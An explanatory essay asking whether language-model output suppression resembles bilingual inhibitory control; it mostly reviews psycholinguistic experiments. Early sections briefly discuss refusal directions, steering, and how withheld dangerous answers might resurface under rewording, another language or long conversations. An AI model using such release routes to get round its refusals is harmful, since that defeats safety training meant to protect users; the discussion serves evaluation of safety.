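# Does output suppression in language models work like bilingual inhibition, and can load or context release it?

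## What it means to hold an output back

Output suppression means that a word, an answer or a behaviour rarely or never appears, whatever the cause. It happens routinely when bilingual people speak. When a Spanish–English speaker says "but" in an English sentence, the Spanish equivalent, "pero", stays unspoken even though it is also active in the speaker's mind. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to do something similar. If a model is told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives and it complies, the word never appears, although the model could have written it at any point. Developers also train models to withhold whole kinds of answer, such as instructions for making weapons.

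Bilinguals who read mixed-language paragraphs aloud in experiments occasionally translate a word without meaning to, saying "the" where the page has "la". Quinn, Ferreira and Gollan (2026) used this task in *Language switches can be monitored but not fully controlled*, with test words that included "but" and "pero". Psychologists call such a slip an intrusion, and they call whatever normally prevents it language control. Some control seems necessary, because the unused language does not go away. *Language Contact in Bilingual Brains* describes a bilingual's two languages as impossible to turn off, though speakers can turn them down. The most prominent theory of how they do this is David Green's inhibitory control model, in which speakers actively inhibit the stronger language.

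The kitchen example comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They point out that a model might never write "knife" and still drift towards cutting boards and chopping, because something knife-related remains active inside it. They ask whether an instruction of this kind weakens the internal representation of the forbidden thing or only keeps the word out of the output. Such an instruction is also awkward because it has to mention the thing it forbids, as in "Do not mention X", the form that Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) study in *Don't Think of the White Bear*.

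### How a language model produces a word

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These are its *output probabilities*. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) describes this cycle formally. An instruction about knives is more tokens in the same text.

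The model turns the incoming text into probabilities through a series of *layers*, stages of arithmetic that run one after another. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. *Attention* is the part of a layer that carries information from one token's position to another's, so that a word near the end of a long answer can still depend on an instruction at the beginning. The model's *weights* are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and unlike activations, they don't change with each new text. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by continuing a trained model's training on new examples or towards a new objective.

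Researchers talk about *directions in activation space* because a list of a few thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. A concept often corresponds roughly to one direction, and the further a model's activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present. To measure this, researchers multiply the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. They have found a direction for refusal, and they can change what a model does by adding or subtracting a direction while it runs, which is called steering. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that fails in some settings. They also warn that finding one direction for refusal does not rule out other representations of refusal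 elsewhere in the same model.

We can infer little about the cause of an output probability from its value, because of the last step of the computation. The model gives each candidate token a score, turns the scores into positive numbers by taking exponentials, and divides each by the total so the probabilities add up to one. A token's probability can therefore fall because its own score fell or because another token's score rose. Suppose there are only three tokens and their scores start out equal.

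| What changes | knife | spoon | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The number for "spoon" grows twentyfold | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| The number for "knife" shrinks to about a tenth | 4.5% | 47.7% | 47.7% |

The model produces "knife" equally often in the last two rows, so only a comparison with the bystander, "bowl", distinguishes them. If the score for "spoon" has risen, "knife" is unchanged and still level with "bowl". If the score for "knife" has fallen, it is far below that of "bowl". But this comparison covers only the final step. A low score for "knife" might result from competition in an earlier layer, or from the model never having learned the word properly.

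### Inhibition, competition and removal

*Inhibition* is a process that lowers the activation of a representation while leaving it intact and available. (In psychology, "activation" means how ready a word or thought is for use, which is a looser notion than a model's lists of numbers.) Michael Anderson, a neuroscientist who studies how people stop unwanted memories, gives an example in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Inhibitory Control of Thought* (Anderson, Crespo-Garcia and Subbulakshmi, 2024). He once knocked a potted plant off a windowsill and shot out a hand to catch it, but stopped centimetres short when he realised it was a cactus. Something cancelled the movement after it had begun, while his ability to catch things remained intact.

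On the *competition account*, an output is missing because a competing output is more active, and nothing suppresses the missing one. In the same way, a vacuum cleaner can drown out a radio without changing the radio's volume. A bilingual person says "but" in an English conversation because English words have stronger support there, and that may be enough to explain why they don't say "pero".

*Removal* is the loss of the ability to produce the output. Someone who never memorized a friend's number and deletes it from their phone can't dial it until they get it again. For a model, removal would mean that no rewording of the request, change of language or amount of surrounding text could bring the output back.

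Inhibition, competition and removal can occur together. Training might weaken a model's knowledge of a topic and also strengthen a stock refusal, so that a missing answer is partly removed and partly outcompeted. The three differ in how the output can be recovered. An inhibited output needs the inhibiting process to weaken, an outcompeted one needs its rival to weaken or its own support to grow, and a removed one has to be learned again.

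### Does "inhibition" name a process or a result?

Psychologists have argued over the word "inhibition" for more than a century. In *The Concept of Inhibition in Cognition*, Colin MacLeod traces much of the confusion to people using the word sometimes for a measurable effect, sometimes for a theory of what causes that effect, and often for both at once.

MacLeod's leading example is negative priming. A participant sees two items, responds to one and ignores the other. If the ignored item becomes the target on the next trial, the participant responds more slowly than usual. One explanation is that the participant inhibited the item while ignoring it, and undoing that inhibition takes time. Another is that seeing the item again brings back a memory of having ignored it, which conflicts with the present task, and resolving the conflict takes time. Both explanations predict the delay, so calling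 the delay "inhibition" assumes that the first is correct. MacLeod also warns against circular reasoning, in which researchers attribute interference to inhibition and then define inhibition by the interference.

A second difficulty is choosing the baseline. Experimenters judge a response as slow by comparing it with a neutral condition, and a poor choice of that condition can make a boost to one item look like damage to another.

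MacLeod also accepts that neurons inhibit other neurons, but he denies that this settles whether people inhibit thoughts. The two claims use the same word at different levels of analysis. Similarly, a language model's weights include many negative numbers, each of which lowers some quantity in the computation, but it does not follow that the model inhibits the concept of a knife.

MacLeod defines inhibition broadly, as the stopping or overriding of a mental process, whether completely or partly. He adds that it would typically slow a process or make it less likely, and would seldom abolish it. The definition is useful but loose. A strong rival might be said to "override" a weak one, so competition would count as inhibition and the disagreement between the two accounts would disappear, but only by definition. Keeping them apart requires the narrower sense of inhibition, in which something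 acts on the held-back representation itself.

In MacLeod's view, the most compelling behavioural test for that narrower process uses a new cue. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try not to think of the second. Later, the experimenter asks for the second word using a prompt that was never part of the pair. If recall is still poor, memory for the word itself seems to be impaired, since the test doesn't rely on the old link. MacLeod calls the criterion neither definitive nor sufficient, and notes that some laboratories had failed to reproduce the effect.

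Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, go further and propose treating inhibition as a goal rather than a process. A person who resists a cupcake has reached the goal of not eating it, perhaps by leaving the room or by thinking of something unappetising about the icing. In the stop-signal task, participants press a key as fast as they can but must hold back when a tone sounds, and much of their success can come from mental preparation. Psychologists also often measure inhibition with the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, but a participant can do well simply by attending to the colour.

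Researchers often compare a self-control technique with a group told to "use inhibition". In Werner and colleagues' view, that instruction gives people a goal but no method, so each person improvises and the comparison group uses a mix of unknown strategies. They make exceptions for neurons and, possibly, for stopping movements. Anderson's cactus may therefore be one of the few examples that both camps would accept.

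Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, take inhibitory control to be a real mechanism that suppresses representations, in thought as well as in movement, and they treat poor recall from a new cue as a sign of it. They also distinguish two instructions. Under *direct suppression*, people stop a memory from coming to mind without putting anything in its place, while under *thought substitution* they call up a different thought. An observer could easily confuse the two because both keep the unwanted memory away, but Anderson and colleagues hold that the brain mechanisms differ substantially.

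If they are right, Werner and colleagues go too far in giving up on the process. The point about measurement still holds, though. Anderson's own pair of instructions illustrates that nobody can tell how someone avoided thinking of a thing just from the fact that they didn't think of it. It is sensible to call the result suppression and save "inhibition" for cases where there is evidence of something pushing a representation down. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of animal research, quotes a description of it as a "terminological morass".

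### What a low rate of bad outputs leaves open

If a model refuses ten thousand dangerous requests, its developer has good evidence about how it handles those requests and others much like them, but much weaker evidence about what produced the refusals. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same output for every input while running radically different computations. They add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but ten thousand refusals could come from a model that has lost the knowledge or from one that still has all of it.

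The difference matters once conditions change. If training has removed the knowledge, an attacker can't recover it by rewording the request. If the knowledge is intact but a refusal outcompetes it, anything that strengthens the dangerous answer relative to the refusal could lead the model to give it. If some process inside the model inhibits the answer, safety depends on that process working reliably, including in long conversations, in unfamiliar languages and after further training.

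Bilingual speech poses the same problem of interpretation. When bilinguals read aloud, intrusions occur mostly on words written in their dominant language, the one in which words come more easily. Quinn and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Readers may inhibit the dominant language while speaking the other one, then have trouble switching back. Or they may process dominant-language words so efficiently that they skip them or look at them too briefly, in which case the intrusions don't come from inhibiting those words.

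An unwanted output that does appear is just as ambiguous. Werner and colleagues observe that people who choose pizza over salad look as though their self-control has failed, when they may have planned for the pizza and had no urge to resist. In a model, a suppressing process may have been working and then weakened (*release*), or it may never have started in that context (*non-engagement*). A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in another language could be showing either. Only release would resemble a bilingual speaker whose suppression of one language weakens.

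The first question is whether language models hold outputs back in anything like the way the inhibitory account says bilinguals do, by suppressing a representation that stays intact. The second is whether load or a change of context can release what they hold back. Load in a person is a second demand on attention, while in a model it is text or tasks added between an instruction and the output the instruction was supposed to govern.

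## The inhibitory control model of bilingual speech

A Spanish–English bilingual who sees the printed word "dog" can read it aloud, translate it or decide whether it is a real English word. By the 1990s psychologists had models of how bilinguals store words and meanings, but these did not explain how a person does one of these tasks rather than another. David Green, a psychologist at University College London, proposed the inhibitory control model in 1998 to fill that gap. *Not by words alone* (1998), one of several commentaries on Green's paper, treats the gap as real and the model as a preliminary account of the control bilinguals would need.

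Green assumes that people control speech much as they control other actions. A speaker forms an intention, several possible responses become active, and some process must ensure that the speaker produces the intended one.

### From an intention to a word

Samuel (2016), in *Do bilinguals inhibit one language to speak another?*, explains the model with the example of a bilingual who wants to say "dog" and not "perro". The speaker starts with the goal of naming the animal in English. A component called the conceptualiser then generates the concept DOG, which activates the words for it in both languages. If Spanish is the speaker's dominant language, "perro" may well be the more active of the two.

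The goal affects the words through *language task schemas*. In psychology, a schema is a stored structure of knowledge, such as what a person knows about doing the laundry or cooking a meal (both examples are from de Groot (1998), in *Retroactive or proactive control of the bilingual system*). A language task schema is the equivalent for a task like naming pictures in English. It specifies which language to use and how to set up the language system for the task. The setup matters because speaking and recognising words make different demands on that system, as *Asymmetric Switch Costs in Numeral Naming and Number Word Reading* points out.

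Schemas compete with one another, and the *supervisory attentional system* raises the activation of the one that fits the goal, here "speak English", relative to "speak Spanish". Green took this system from Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's general theory of action, in which it handles situations that routine can't. *Mental control and language selection* (1998), another of the commentaries, counts this as a strength because psychologists already had reasons outside language research to believe in such a system. Using a general system to keep a speaker's languages apart also leads the model to predict that language control has something in common with the control of other actions.

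The remaining steps take place among *lemmas*. A lemma is a word's entry in the mental dictionary, containing its meaning and grammar but not its sounds. Each lemma has a tag that marks its language. Green proposed that the active schema uses these tags to inhibit potential competitors. The English schema, for example, lowers the activation of "perro" because of its Spanish tag, before the speaker retrieves the word's sounds. "Perro" remains intact in the dictionary, and the speaker can use it again once the inhibition lifts.

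Control therefore operates on both schemas and lemmas. A speaker can prepare a schema in advance, but the inhibition of lemmas has to wait. Paap, Mason and colleagues (2019), in *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency*, describe someone who has been naming pictures in Spanish and sees a cue to switch to English. The person can then select the English schema, but no Spanish words are inhibited yet. When a picture of a cat appears, the person starts planning a name, and "cat" and "gato" come into conflict. The schema then inhibits all the Spanish lemmas in proportion to how strongly the picture activated them, so "gato" is inhibited most.

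Zhu and Sowman (2020), in *Whole-Language and Item-Specific Inhibition in Bilingual Language Switching*, distinguish control over a whole language from control over particular words. Whether speakers need both is debatable. The paper reports de Groot's argument that control over particular words would be enough in principle. If a speaker can block every Spanish word that might come out, they don't also need to suppress Spanish as a whole.

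Critics disputed other parts of the model from the start. In *Schemas, tags and inhibition* (1998), a reply to the commentaries, Green lists doubts about how schemas exert control, whether language tags are psychologically real and whether inhibition is the general way people select lemmas. The last doubt bears on the difference between inhibition and competition, because a theory could keep the goal, the concept and the two active words without the inhibition. Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza (2021), in *A common selection mechanism at each linguistic level*, propose such a theory, in which the intention to speak English boosts English words and the most active word is selected.

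Green's later work is less definite about the mechanism than the word "inhibitory" might suggest. *Language control in bilinguals* (Green and Abutalebi, 2013), a revision of the theory, allows that control might inhibit the competing word directly, or that the two words might have inhibitory links to each other, so that boosting "dog" suppresses "perro" indirectly. Both count as inhibition in the narrow sense because "perro" loses activation. But the second needs no signal aimed at "perro", and an observer who saw only the boost to "dog" could easily mistake it for pure competition.

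### Why returning to the dominant language should cost more

The model's most distinctive predictions come from two claims about the amount of inhibition. The first is that inhibition is reactive and grows with the competitor's activation. A word that never becomes active needs no inhibition, a weakly active one needs a little, and a word from the speaker's dominant language needs a lot. The second is that inhibition takes time to lift, and stronger inhibition takes longer. *Electrophysiological Evidence for Domain-General Inhibitory Control during Bilingual Language Switching* states both in terms of proficiency: the better a person knows a language, the more work it takes to suppress it and to reactivate it.

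Together, these claims produce a paradox, which some hypothetical numbers can illustrate. Suppose the dominant language has an activation of 1.0 and the other language 0.6. Suppose also that whenever the speaker says a word in one language, half of the competing language's activation carries over to the next word as inhibition. This inhibition falls by 0.1 every 20 milliseconds, and the speaker can't use a language until its inhibition is gone.

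To say a word in the weaker language, a speaker has to inhibit the dominant language, which starts with an activation of 1.0 against 0.6 for the weaker one. Inhibition of 0.5 lowers the dominant language to 0.5, just below the weaker language, so the weaker word can come out. If the next word has to be in the dominant language, the speaker must first lift that inhibition. Switching from the dominant language to the weaker one requires lifting less, because the weaker language was inhibited by only 0.3 while the speaker was using the dominant one.

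| Switch | Inhibition left on the language now needed | Activation at the moment of switching | Time to lift the inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the dominant language | half of 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 ms |
| Into the other language | half of 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 ms |

Returning to the easier language therefore takes 40 milliseconds longer than returning to the harder one. Each figure is a switch cost, the extra time it takes to change languages rather than stay in the same one. The difference between the two switch costs depends on the difference in activation between the languages. If both languages had an activation of 1.0, each switch would take an extra 100 milliseconds, so the model predicts little or no asymmetry for people who are equally good at both. Experimenters have often found a larger switch cost for returning to the dominant language, though not under all conditions, as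 Zhu and Sowman note.

The asymmetry also depends on the assumption about recovery. Suppose instead that people name a picture without waiting for the inhibition to lift, and that naming time is inversely proportional to the word's activation at that moment. Each language has lost half its activation, so naming takes twice as long in each. The weaker language was slower to begin with, so doubling its time adds more milliseconds, and the same inhibition now produces a larger switch cost in the weaker language instead of the stronger one.

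Paap and colleagues raise a related problem in discussing negative priming, the delay in responding to something one has just ignored. If people applied exactly as much inhibition as they needed, a distractor from the dominant language would need more inhibition than one from the weaker language, but both would return to their normal resting levels, with nothing left to undo. A lasting asymmetry requires the inhibition to overshoot and push the dominant language below its resting level. The worked example builds in an overshoot by taking 1.0 and 0.6 as normal levels and subtracting from them. Paap and colleagues argue that, without a computational model, theorists make choices like these without stating them. A larger slowdown for the dominant language would thus support the inhibitory account together with particular assumptions about strength and recovery, and a failure to find one might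 count against only the assumptions.

The amount of inhibition might also depend on how much mental resource the speaker has available. Green's earlier framework, *Control, activation, and resource* (1986), covers both healthy bilinguals and bilinguals with brain damage. It proposes that speakers use up a limited resource when they regulate the activation of their languages. A speaker who runs short of it could have trouble controlling a language even if their knowledge of that language is intact. Of Green's ideas, this one most directly suggests that a second demand on attention might let a suppressed language through, but only if that demand drew on the same resource.

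### Translation

A bilingual chatting in English doesn't need Spanish words, but one translating "perro" into English has to understand the Spanish word and then avoid saying it. Suppressing Spanish from the outset would remove the competing word but would also interfere with reading it.

The model handles translation through schemas that correspond to tasks, not simply to languages. The schema for translating from Spanish into English requires Spanish input and English output, unlike the schema for naming pictures in English. It inhibits words that compete for production, but because this inhibition is reactive, it comes too late to disrupt translation. The printed word "perro" activates its lemma, which activates the concept DOG, which in turn activates "dog". By the time the schema inhibits "perro", the concept is already active and can support "dog" without it. Separate schemas for speaking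 and translating also allow for a rare condition in which patients can translate into a language they cannot otherwise speak.

This explanation covers the output more fully than the input. In his reply to the commentaries, Green conceded that the 1998 paper had glossed over word recognition. The model therefore does not specify how active "perro" must become before the reader understands it, or how soon afterwards inhibition can safely begin.

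Green applied the model to a 1994 finding by Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart. They had asked fluent Dutch–English bilinguals to translate lists of words. Some lists grouped the words by category, such as all the fruits and then all the vehicles, while others mixed the categories. Grouping slowed people down when they translated from their first language into their second, but not when they translated from their second into their first.

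Kroll and Stewart explained the result with their *revised hierarchical model*. As *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* describes the model, each language has its own store of words, both stores connect to a shared store of concepts, and direct links connect words in one language to words in the other. In Kroll and Stewart's account, people translate into their second language through the word's meaning, but can translate into their first by using the direct link. A run of fruit names keeps the whole category active in the store of concepts, which activates many fruit words at once. These words compete when people translate through meaning, and using the direct link avoids that competition.

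Green expanded this explanation using inhibitory control. In the inhibitory control model, source-language words are competitors that the translator has to keep out of speech. For example, a Dutch speaker might have to translate "peer" as "pear" in the middle of a series of fruits. The Dutch fruit names are already in the speaker's stronger language, and the category makes them more active than usual. Because inhibition has to grow with activation, the speaker must inhibit them strongly. Translating from English to Dutch takes less inhibition because the competing English words are weaker.

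Inhibition by language tag can't resolve all of the competition, however. When the Dutch speaker is looking for "pear", the English words "apple" and "plum" are active too, and a schema that inhibits Dutch words doesn't suppress them because they carry the same tag as "pear". Only the closer match between "pear" and the intended concept can distinguish it from the others, and that is ordinary selection of the most active word. So the category result shows that the inhibitory model can accommodate a known effect, but Kroll and Stewart had already explained it without assuming that a language is inhibited. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* mentions criticism that studies have not consistently found the differences between directions of translation that their model predicts.

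### How the setting changes the demands on control

The 1998 model describes what a bilingual does to produce the right word, but bilinguals use their languages in very different ways. Some speak one language at work and another at home. Others switch several times in an afternoon depending on who is present, and still others mix both languages in the same sentence with friends who do the same. In their adaptive control hypothesis, Green and Abutalebi argue that these habits shape the control processes themselves. They propose that years of a certain kind of conversation change how efficiently a control process works, or how well it works with other processes, which goes beyond the familiar observation that people concentrate harder after a mistake.

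| Setting | How people use their languages | Relation between the two schemas | Where demand is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | Each language in its own environment, such as work or home | Competing | Keeping to the goal and suppressing interference |
| Dual-language | Both in one environment, usually with different people | Competing | The same, more strongly, along with noticing when to switch and switching |
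| Dense code-switching | Both mixed freely within sentences | Cooperating | Fitting words from one language into the grammar of the other |

Green and Abutalebi distinguish eight control processes and illustrate most of them with an office in Iran. Farsi-speaking staff are talking English for a visitor, so they have to maintain the goal of speaking English, monitor for conflict with Farsi and suppress the interference. Then a colleague arrives who speaks Farsi but no English. To include the newcomer, a speaker has to detect this cue, stop the English response under way, disengage from the task of speaking English and engage the task of speaking Farsi.

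The eighth process, opportunistic planning, isn't used in that office. It means using whichever words come most readily, from either language, and it occurs in communities that mix languages freely. A speaker of French and Alsatian, for instance, may take the French verb "choisir" (to choose), add a Germanic ending and say "choisieren". Someone keeping the languages apart would have to suppress the French word and find the German "wählen". In mixed speech the two schemas cooperate, so strong suppression is much less necessary. Green and Abutalebi think this kind of speech still takes effort, since combining two grammars in mid-sentence requires precise timing.

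The arrival of the Farsi speaker creates what Green and Abutalebi call a control dilemma. The better the staff have suppressed Farsi, the more steadily they speak English, but the less responsive they are to a sign that they should change languages. People in single-language settings rarely face this problem, whereas people in dual-language settings face it constantly and, according to the hypothesis, learn to get around it. Green and Abutalebi suggest testing this with a Stroop trial, in which participants have to suppress a printed word, followed by a trial in which a printed cue tells them to change language. People from single-language or code-switching settings who are good at ignoring the word should be slow to respond to the cue, because it is also printed. People from dual-language settings who are good at ignoring the word should not have this difficulty.

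As people practice speaking a second language, its words become more active and compete more strongly with those of the first. If control stayed the same, greater proficiency would bring more interference and could make speech less fluent. Green and Abutalebi call this a computational paradox and propose that people adapt by improving their control of interference as they learn the language.

Under the revised model, people who mix languages freely may show no switch cost when they choose to change language within a sentence, since they have not been suppressing either language much. The same people should still show one when an experimenter's cue dictates the language for naming each picture, because the task makes the schemas compete again. A missing switch cost would therefore be some evidence against the theory in the cued task, but not in voluntary switching.

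That flexibility makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. Green and Abutalebi accept that the hypothesis fails if a person's usual setting makes no difference. They also recognise that anyone can adapt to the demands of an experiment while taking part in it, so almost any result might be explained as adaptation. They therefore suggest looking at how quickly people adapt. People whose daily conversations resemble the experiment should settle into the right kind of control sooner than everyone else, and immediately under the best conditions.

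## Whether bilingual speakers inhibit at all

If adaptation can explain almost any result, the inhibitory control model needs support from effects that only inhibition would produce. Declerck and Koch (2023), in *The concept of inhibition in bilingual control*, reviewed four prominent candidates. Switching into their dominant language seems to slow people more than switching into the other one. They are slow to return to a language they have just left. When mixing two languages, they sometimes name things more slowly in the dominant one, and they can do worse in a language after using another for a while. Declerck and Koch concluded that inhibition may provide a coherent framework for bilingual speech, but that researchers still had to replicate these effects more firmly and scrutinise the alternative explanations.

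Most alternatives to the inhibition account propose that bilingual speakers increase the activation of the language they want to use rather than suppress the other one. The two explanations are hard to tell apart.

### The uneven cost of switching

In 1999, Renata Meuter and Alan Allport reported that switching languages slowed bilinguals more in one direction than the other. They had bilinguals name digits shown with a blue or yellow rectangle, whose colour indicated the language to use. Declerck and Philipp (2015) explain in *A review of control processes and their locus in language switching* that the result depended on proficiency. Second-language learners slowed down more when switching into their dominant language, while highly proficient bilinguals slowed down about equally in both directions. Both results fit Green's model.

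A speaker who never inhibits anything could show the same pattern. Take the strengths from the earlier worked example, 1.0 for the dominant language and 0.6 for the other, and suppose the speaker says a word by raising its language to 1.1. The weaker language needs a boost of 0.5 and the dominant one only 0.1. If half of each boost lingers, the weaker language is still 0.25 above its usual strength when the speaker returns to the dominant one, while the dominant language is only 0.05 above its usual strength when the speaker switches the other way. Returning to the dominant language is again the harder switch, even though the speaker inhibited neither language. Andrea Philipp and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2007.

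The asymmetry could have other causes. People may reject responses that come to mind suspiciously fast on a difficult switch trial, which would mostly delay words from the dominant language. Or the asymmetry may come from the baseline trials, if repeating the dominant language is the only condition without interference. Declerck and Philipp find problems with each of these explanations and suspect that several processes together produce the asymmetry.

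Albert Costa and Mikel Santesteban found a more direct difficulty for Green's account. Their highly proficient Spanish–Catalan bilinguals had equal switch costs even when one of the two languages in the task was English, their much weaker language. On Green's account, the gap in strength should have made the costs unequal. Costa and Santesteban proposed that such speakers use *language-specific selection*, in which they consider only words from the intended language, so words from the other language need no inhibition even if they are active. However, the asymmetry appeared in later experiments when highly proficient bilinguals used a fourth language or a newly learned one, and Costa's group accepted that these speakers might need some inhibition.

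In *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021) pooled 73 studies with conflicting results, covering 239 experimental conditions. The ordinary switch cost was reliable, at about 54 milliseconds. The extra cost of switching into the dominant language was only about 12 milliseconds. Its 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, ran from 34 milliseconds extra to 11 milliseconds less. This asymmetry was still not reliable when they included only tasks with a language cue, or only tasks that gave people little or no time to prepare. It also did not detectably depend on how evenly matched a person's languages were, though most studies relied on self-rated proficiency.

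That interval includes both no asymmetry and a fairly large one, so the meta-analysis does not rule out the effect, but it does show that experiments cannot be relied on to find it. Some find the opposite, including two in *The influence of prediction on bilingual language production*, where the switch cost was larger in the second language. Participants may have inhibited their dominant language so strongly that the other became dominant during the task. But if inhibition can explain a larger cost in either language, then which language has the larger cost is a poor test of inhibition.

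### Returning to a language just left

Experiments with three languages can separate lingering inhibition from a lingering boost. For example, a trilingual might have to name one picture in German, the next in Turkish and a third in German again. When the second picture appears, German is especially active because it was just in use. If the speaker inhibits German to produce the Turkish word, they will name the third picture more slowly than in the sequence English, Turkish, German, where they switched away from German longer ago and any inhibition of it has had more time to fade.

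If the speaker boosted German two pictures ago, some of that boost should remain and make the return to German faster. Experimenters generally find that the return is slower. They call the difference the *n-2 repetition cost*, because the language repeats the one from two trials before. *Language control is not a one-size-fits-all languages process* (Babcock and Vallesi, 2015) described the cost as a consistent finding in language studies up to that time, including studies of highly proficient bilinguals.

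Language-specific selection was supposed to make inhibition unnecessary for those highly proficient speakers. Declerck, Thoma and colleagues, in *Highly Proficient Bilinguals Implement Inhibition*, tested people fluent in Turkish and German and weaker in English. They found n-2 costs in all three languages, with larger costs in Turkish and German than in English, as Green's model predicts. The same speakers had equal switch costs between Turkish and German, so equal switch costs don't show that a speaker isn't inhibiting. Across other studies, however, stronger languages have not consistently had larger n-2 costs. Declerck and Philipp describe one experiment with a larger cost in the second language than in the third, and another with the reverse.

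Declerck and Philipp knew of no alternative explanation for the n-2 cost when they wrote their review, but one has since gained support from experiments in which people switch between simple tasks that don't involve language. Performing a task leaves a memory that links the cue, the stimulus and the response. When the task recurs, people automatically retrieve its latest memory, which helps if the details match and interferes if they don't. Someone who has just judged a red square and now has to judge a blue circle may therefore be slow because of the mismatch, without any inhibition. According to *The effect of episodic retrieval on inhibition in task switching*, this interference causes a considerable portion of the n-2 cost. Schuch and Keppler (2022), in *N-2 Repetition Costs in Task Switching*, set out to extend that conclusion to memories from more than two trials back.

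Naming pictures in three languages also involves cues, stimuli and responses, so memories of earlier trials could contribute to the n-2 cost there. This dispute closely resembles the one over negative priming. The n-2 cost is still the best of the four pieces of evidence, because it contradicts the simplest version of the boosting account.

### When the dominant language becomes the slower one

Bilingual speakers usually name pictures faster in their dominant language when all the trials in a block use the same language, but some studies have found that they name them more slowly in that language than in their other one when the block mixes the two. This reversed dominance appears both on trials that repeat the previous trial's language and on trials that switch, which suggests proactive control over the whole block.

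On the inhibitory explanation, people inhibit the dominant language throughout a mixed block to make both languages about equally available. Sometimes they inhibit it too much, and it becomes less available than the weaker one. The main rival explanation is that people instead boost the weaker language throughout the block, and sometimes boost it too much.

Gade and colleagues found no reliable reversal across the 73 studies. In mixed blocks, the dominant language was about 9 milliseconds slower than the weaker language, with an interval from 21 milliseconds slower to 3 milliseconds faster. In a *Correction*, Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that they had misreported one analysis. Cued tasks with little or no time to prepare did show a reversal, which they estimated at about 18 milliseconds.

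In *Inhibitory control of the dominant language*, Matthew Goldrick and Tamar Gollan object more broadly that times from mixed blocks mean little without times from single-language blocks for comparison. A virtual-reality experiment, *Multilingualism at the Market*, illustrates the problem. Its participants were slower in Dutch, their first language, than in English when mixing the two, which looks like a reversal. But they were also slower in Dutch in the baseline condition (1,196 versus 1,137 milliseconds), so mixing cannot have caused the whole difference.

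Gade and colleagues had run a supplementary analysis of the studies that included single-language blocks. When Goldrick and Gollan checked its 41 sets of results against the original papers and their authors, they found errors in ten. Two sets had the dominant language down as slower in single-language blocks when it had in fact been faster. They corrected the data, analysed switch and non-switch trials separately and used the logarithms of the naming times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow results. The analysis produced these estimates:

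| | Dominant language | Other language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language blocks | 793 ms | 832 ms | Dominant 39 ms faster |
| Mixed blocks | 911 ms | 886 ms | Dominant 25 ms slower |
| Slowdown from mixing | 118 ms | 54 ms | |

Speakers went from being faster in their dominant language to being slower in it. However, the reanalysis still found that switch costs, the difference between switch and non-switch trials, were about the same for both languages. Goldrick and Gollan agree that an asymmetry in these costs could be explained without inhibition.

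The recording errors matter less than the choice of analysis, since Goldrick and Gollan got much the same result when they put the errors back in. The table shows the dominant language losing 64 milliseconds relative to the other, but without the logarithmic transformation the estimated loss was only about 8 milliseconds and its interval included zero. Goldrick and Gollan defend the transformation because their statistical model then fits its own assumptions better. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the size of the effect still depends on it. When they dropped the single-language baseline, the interval for the dominant language's disadvantage also included zero, though only just. The pooled data therefore give better support to the claim that mixing removes the dominant language's advantage than to the claim that it regularly makes that language the slower one. Goldrick and Gollan regard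 the two as points on one continuum, and add evidence of reversal from intrusions in reading aloud.

Even if the reversal is real, it supports Green only if it comes from inhibition. The table has no control like "bowl", which distinguished a weakened "knife" from a strengthened "spoon". Mixing slowed both languages, but a boost to the weaker language would also slow dominant-language words, by giving them stronger competition. Some studies have found that people name things faster in their weaker language in a mixed block than in a block of that language alone. That looks like a boost, although inhibiting the dominant language would also speed up naming by removing competition.

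Goldrick and Gollan reply that if people can boost their weaker language while mixing two languages, they should also be able to boost it when speaking only that language, which is easier. Monolinguals should likewise be able to boost rare words until they come as quickly as common ones, but neither happens. This is a good argument from simplicity, though it doesn't rule out a boost that occurs only when people mix languages, which Goldrick and Gollan accept is logically possible.

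Costa and Santesteban suggested that bilinguals might instead adjust each language's selection threshold, the activation a word needs before the speaker can choose it. This is hard to distinguish from inhibition, because raising the threshold of every Spanish word by 0.2 has the same effect on selection as subtracting 0.2 from each word's activation. Goldrick and Gollan accordingly call the threshold account a "notational variant" of inhibition. The same problem may arise when comparing bilinguals with a different kind of system, since theorists may describe a mechanism differently without disagreeing about what it does.

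Whatever the mechanism, it seems to affect more than the words in use. *What about proactive language control?* (Declerck, 2019) describes an experiment in which Dutch–English bilinguals named pictures in single-language blocks before and after a mixed block. Afterwards they were slower in Dutch than in English, even for pictures that had not appeared in the mixed block. For pictures they had never named before, they were still faster in Dutch, but by only 35 milliseconds, compared with 103 milliseconds for another set of pictures at the start. Declerck also cites a study by Daniel Kleinman and Tamar Gollan in which this kind of reversal grew as people completed more trials. This kind of control apparently builds up over a long task instead of wearing out, at least under those conditions.

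### After a spell in the other language

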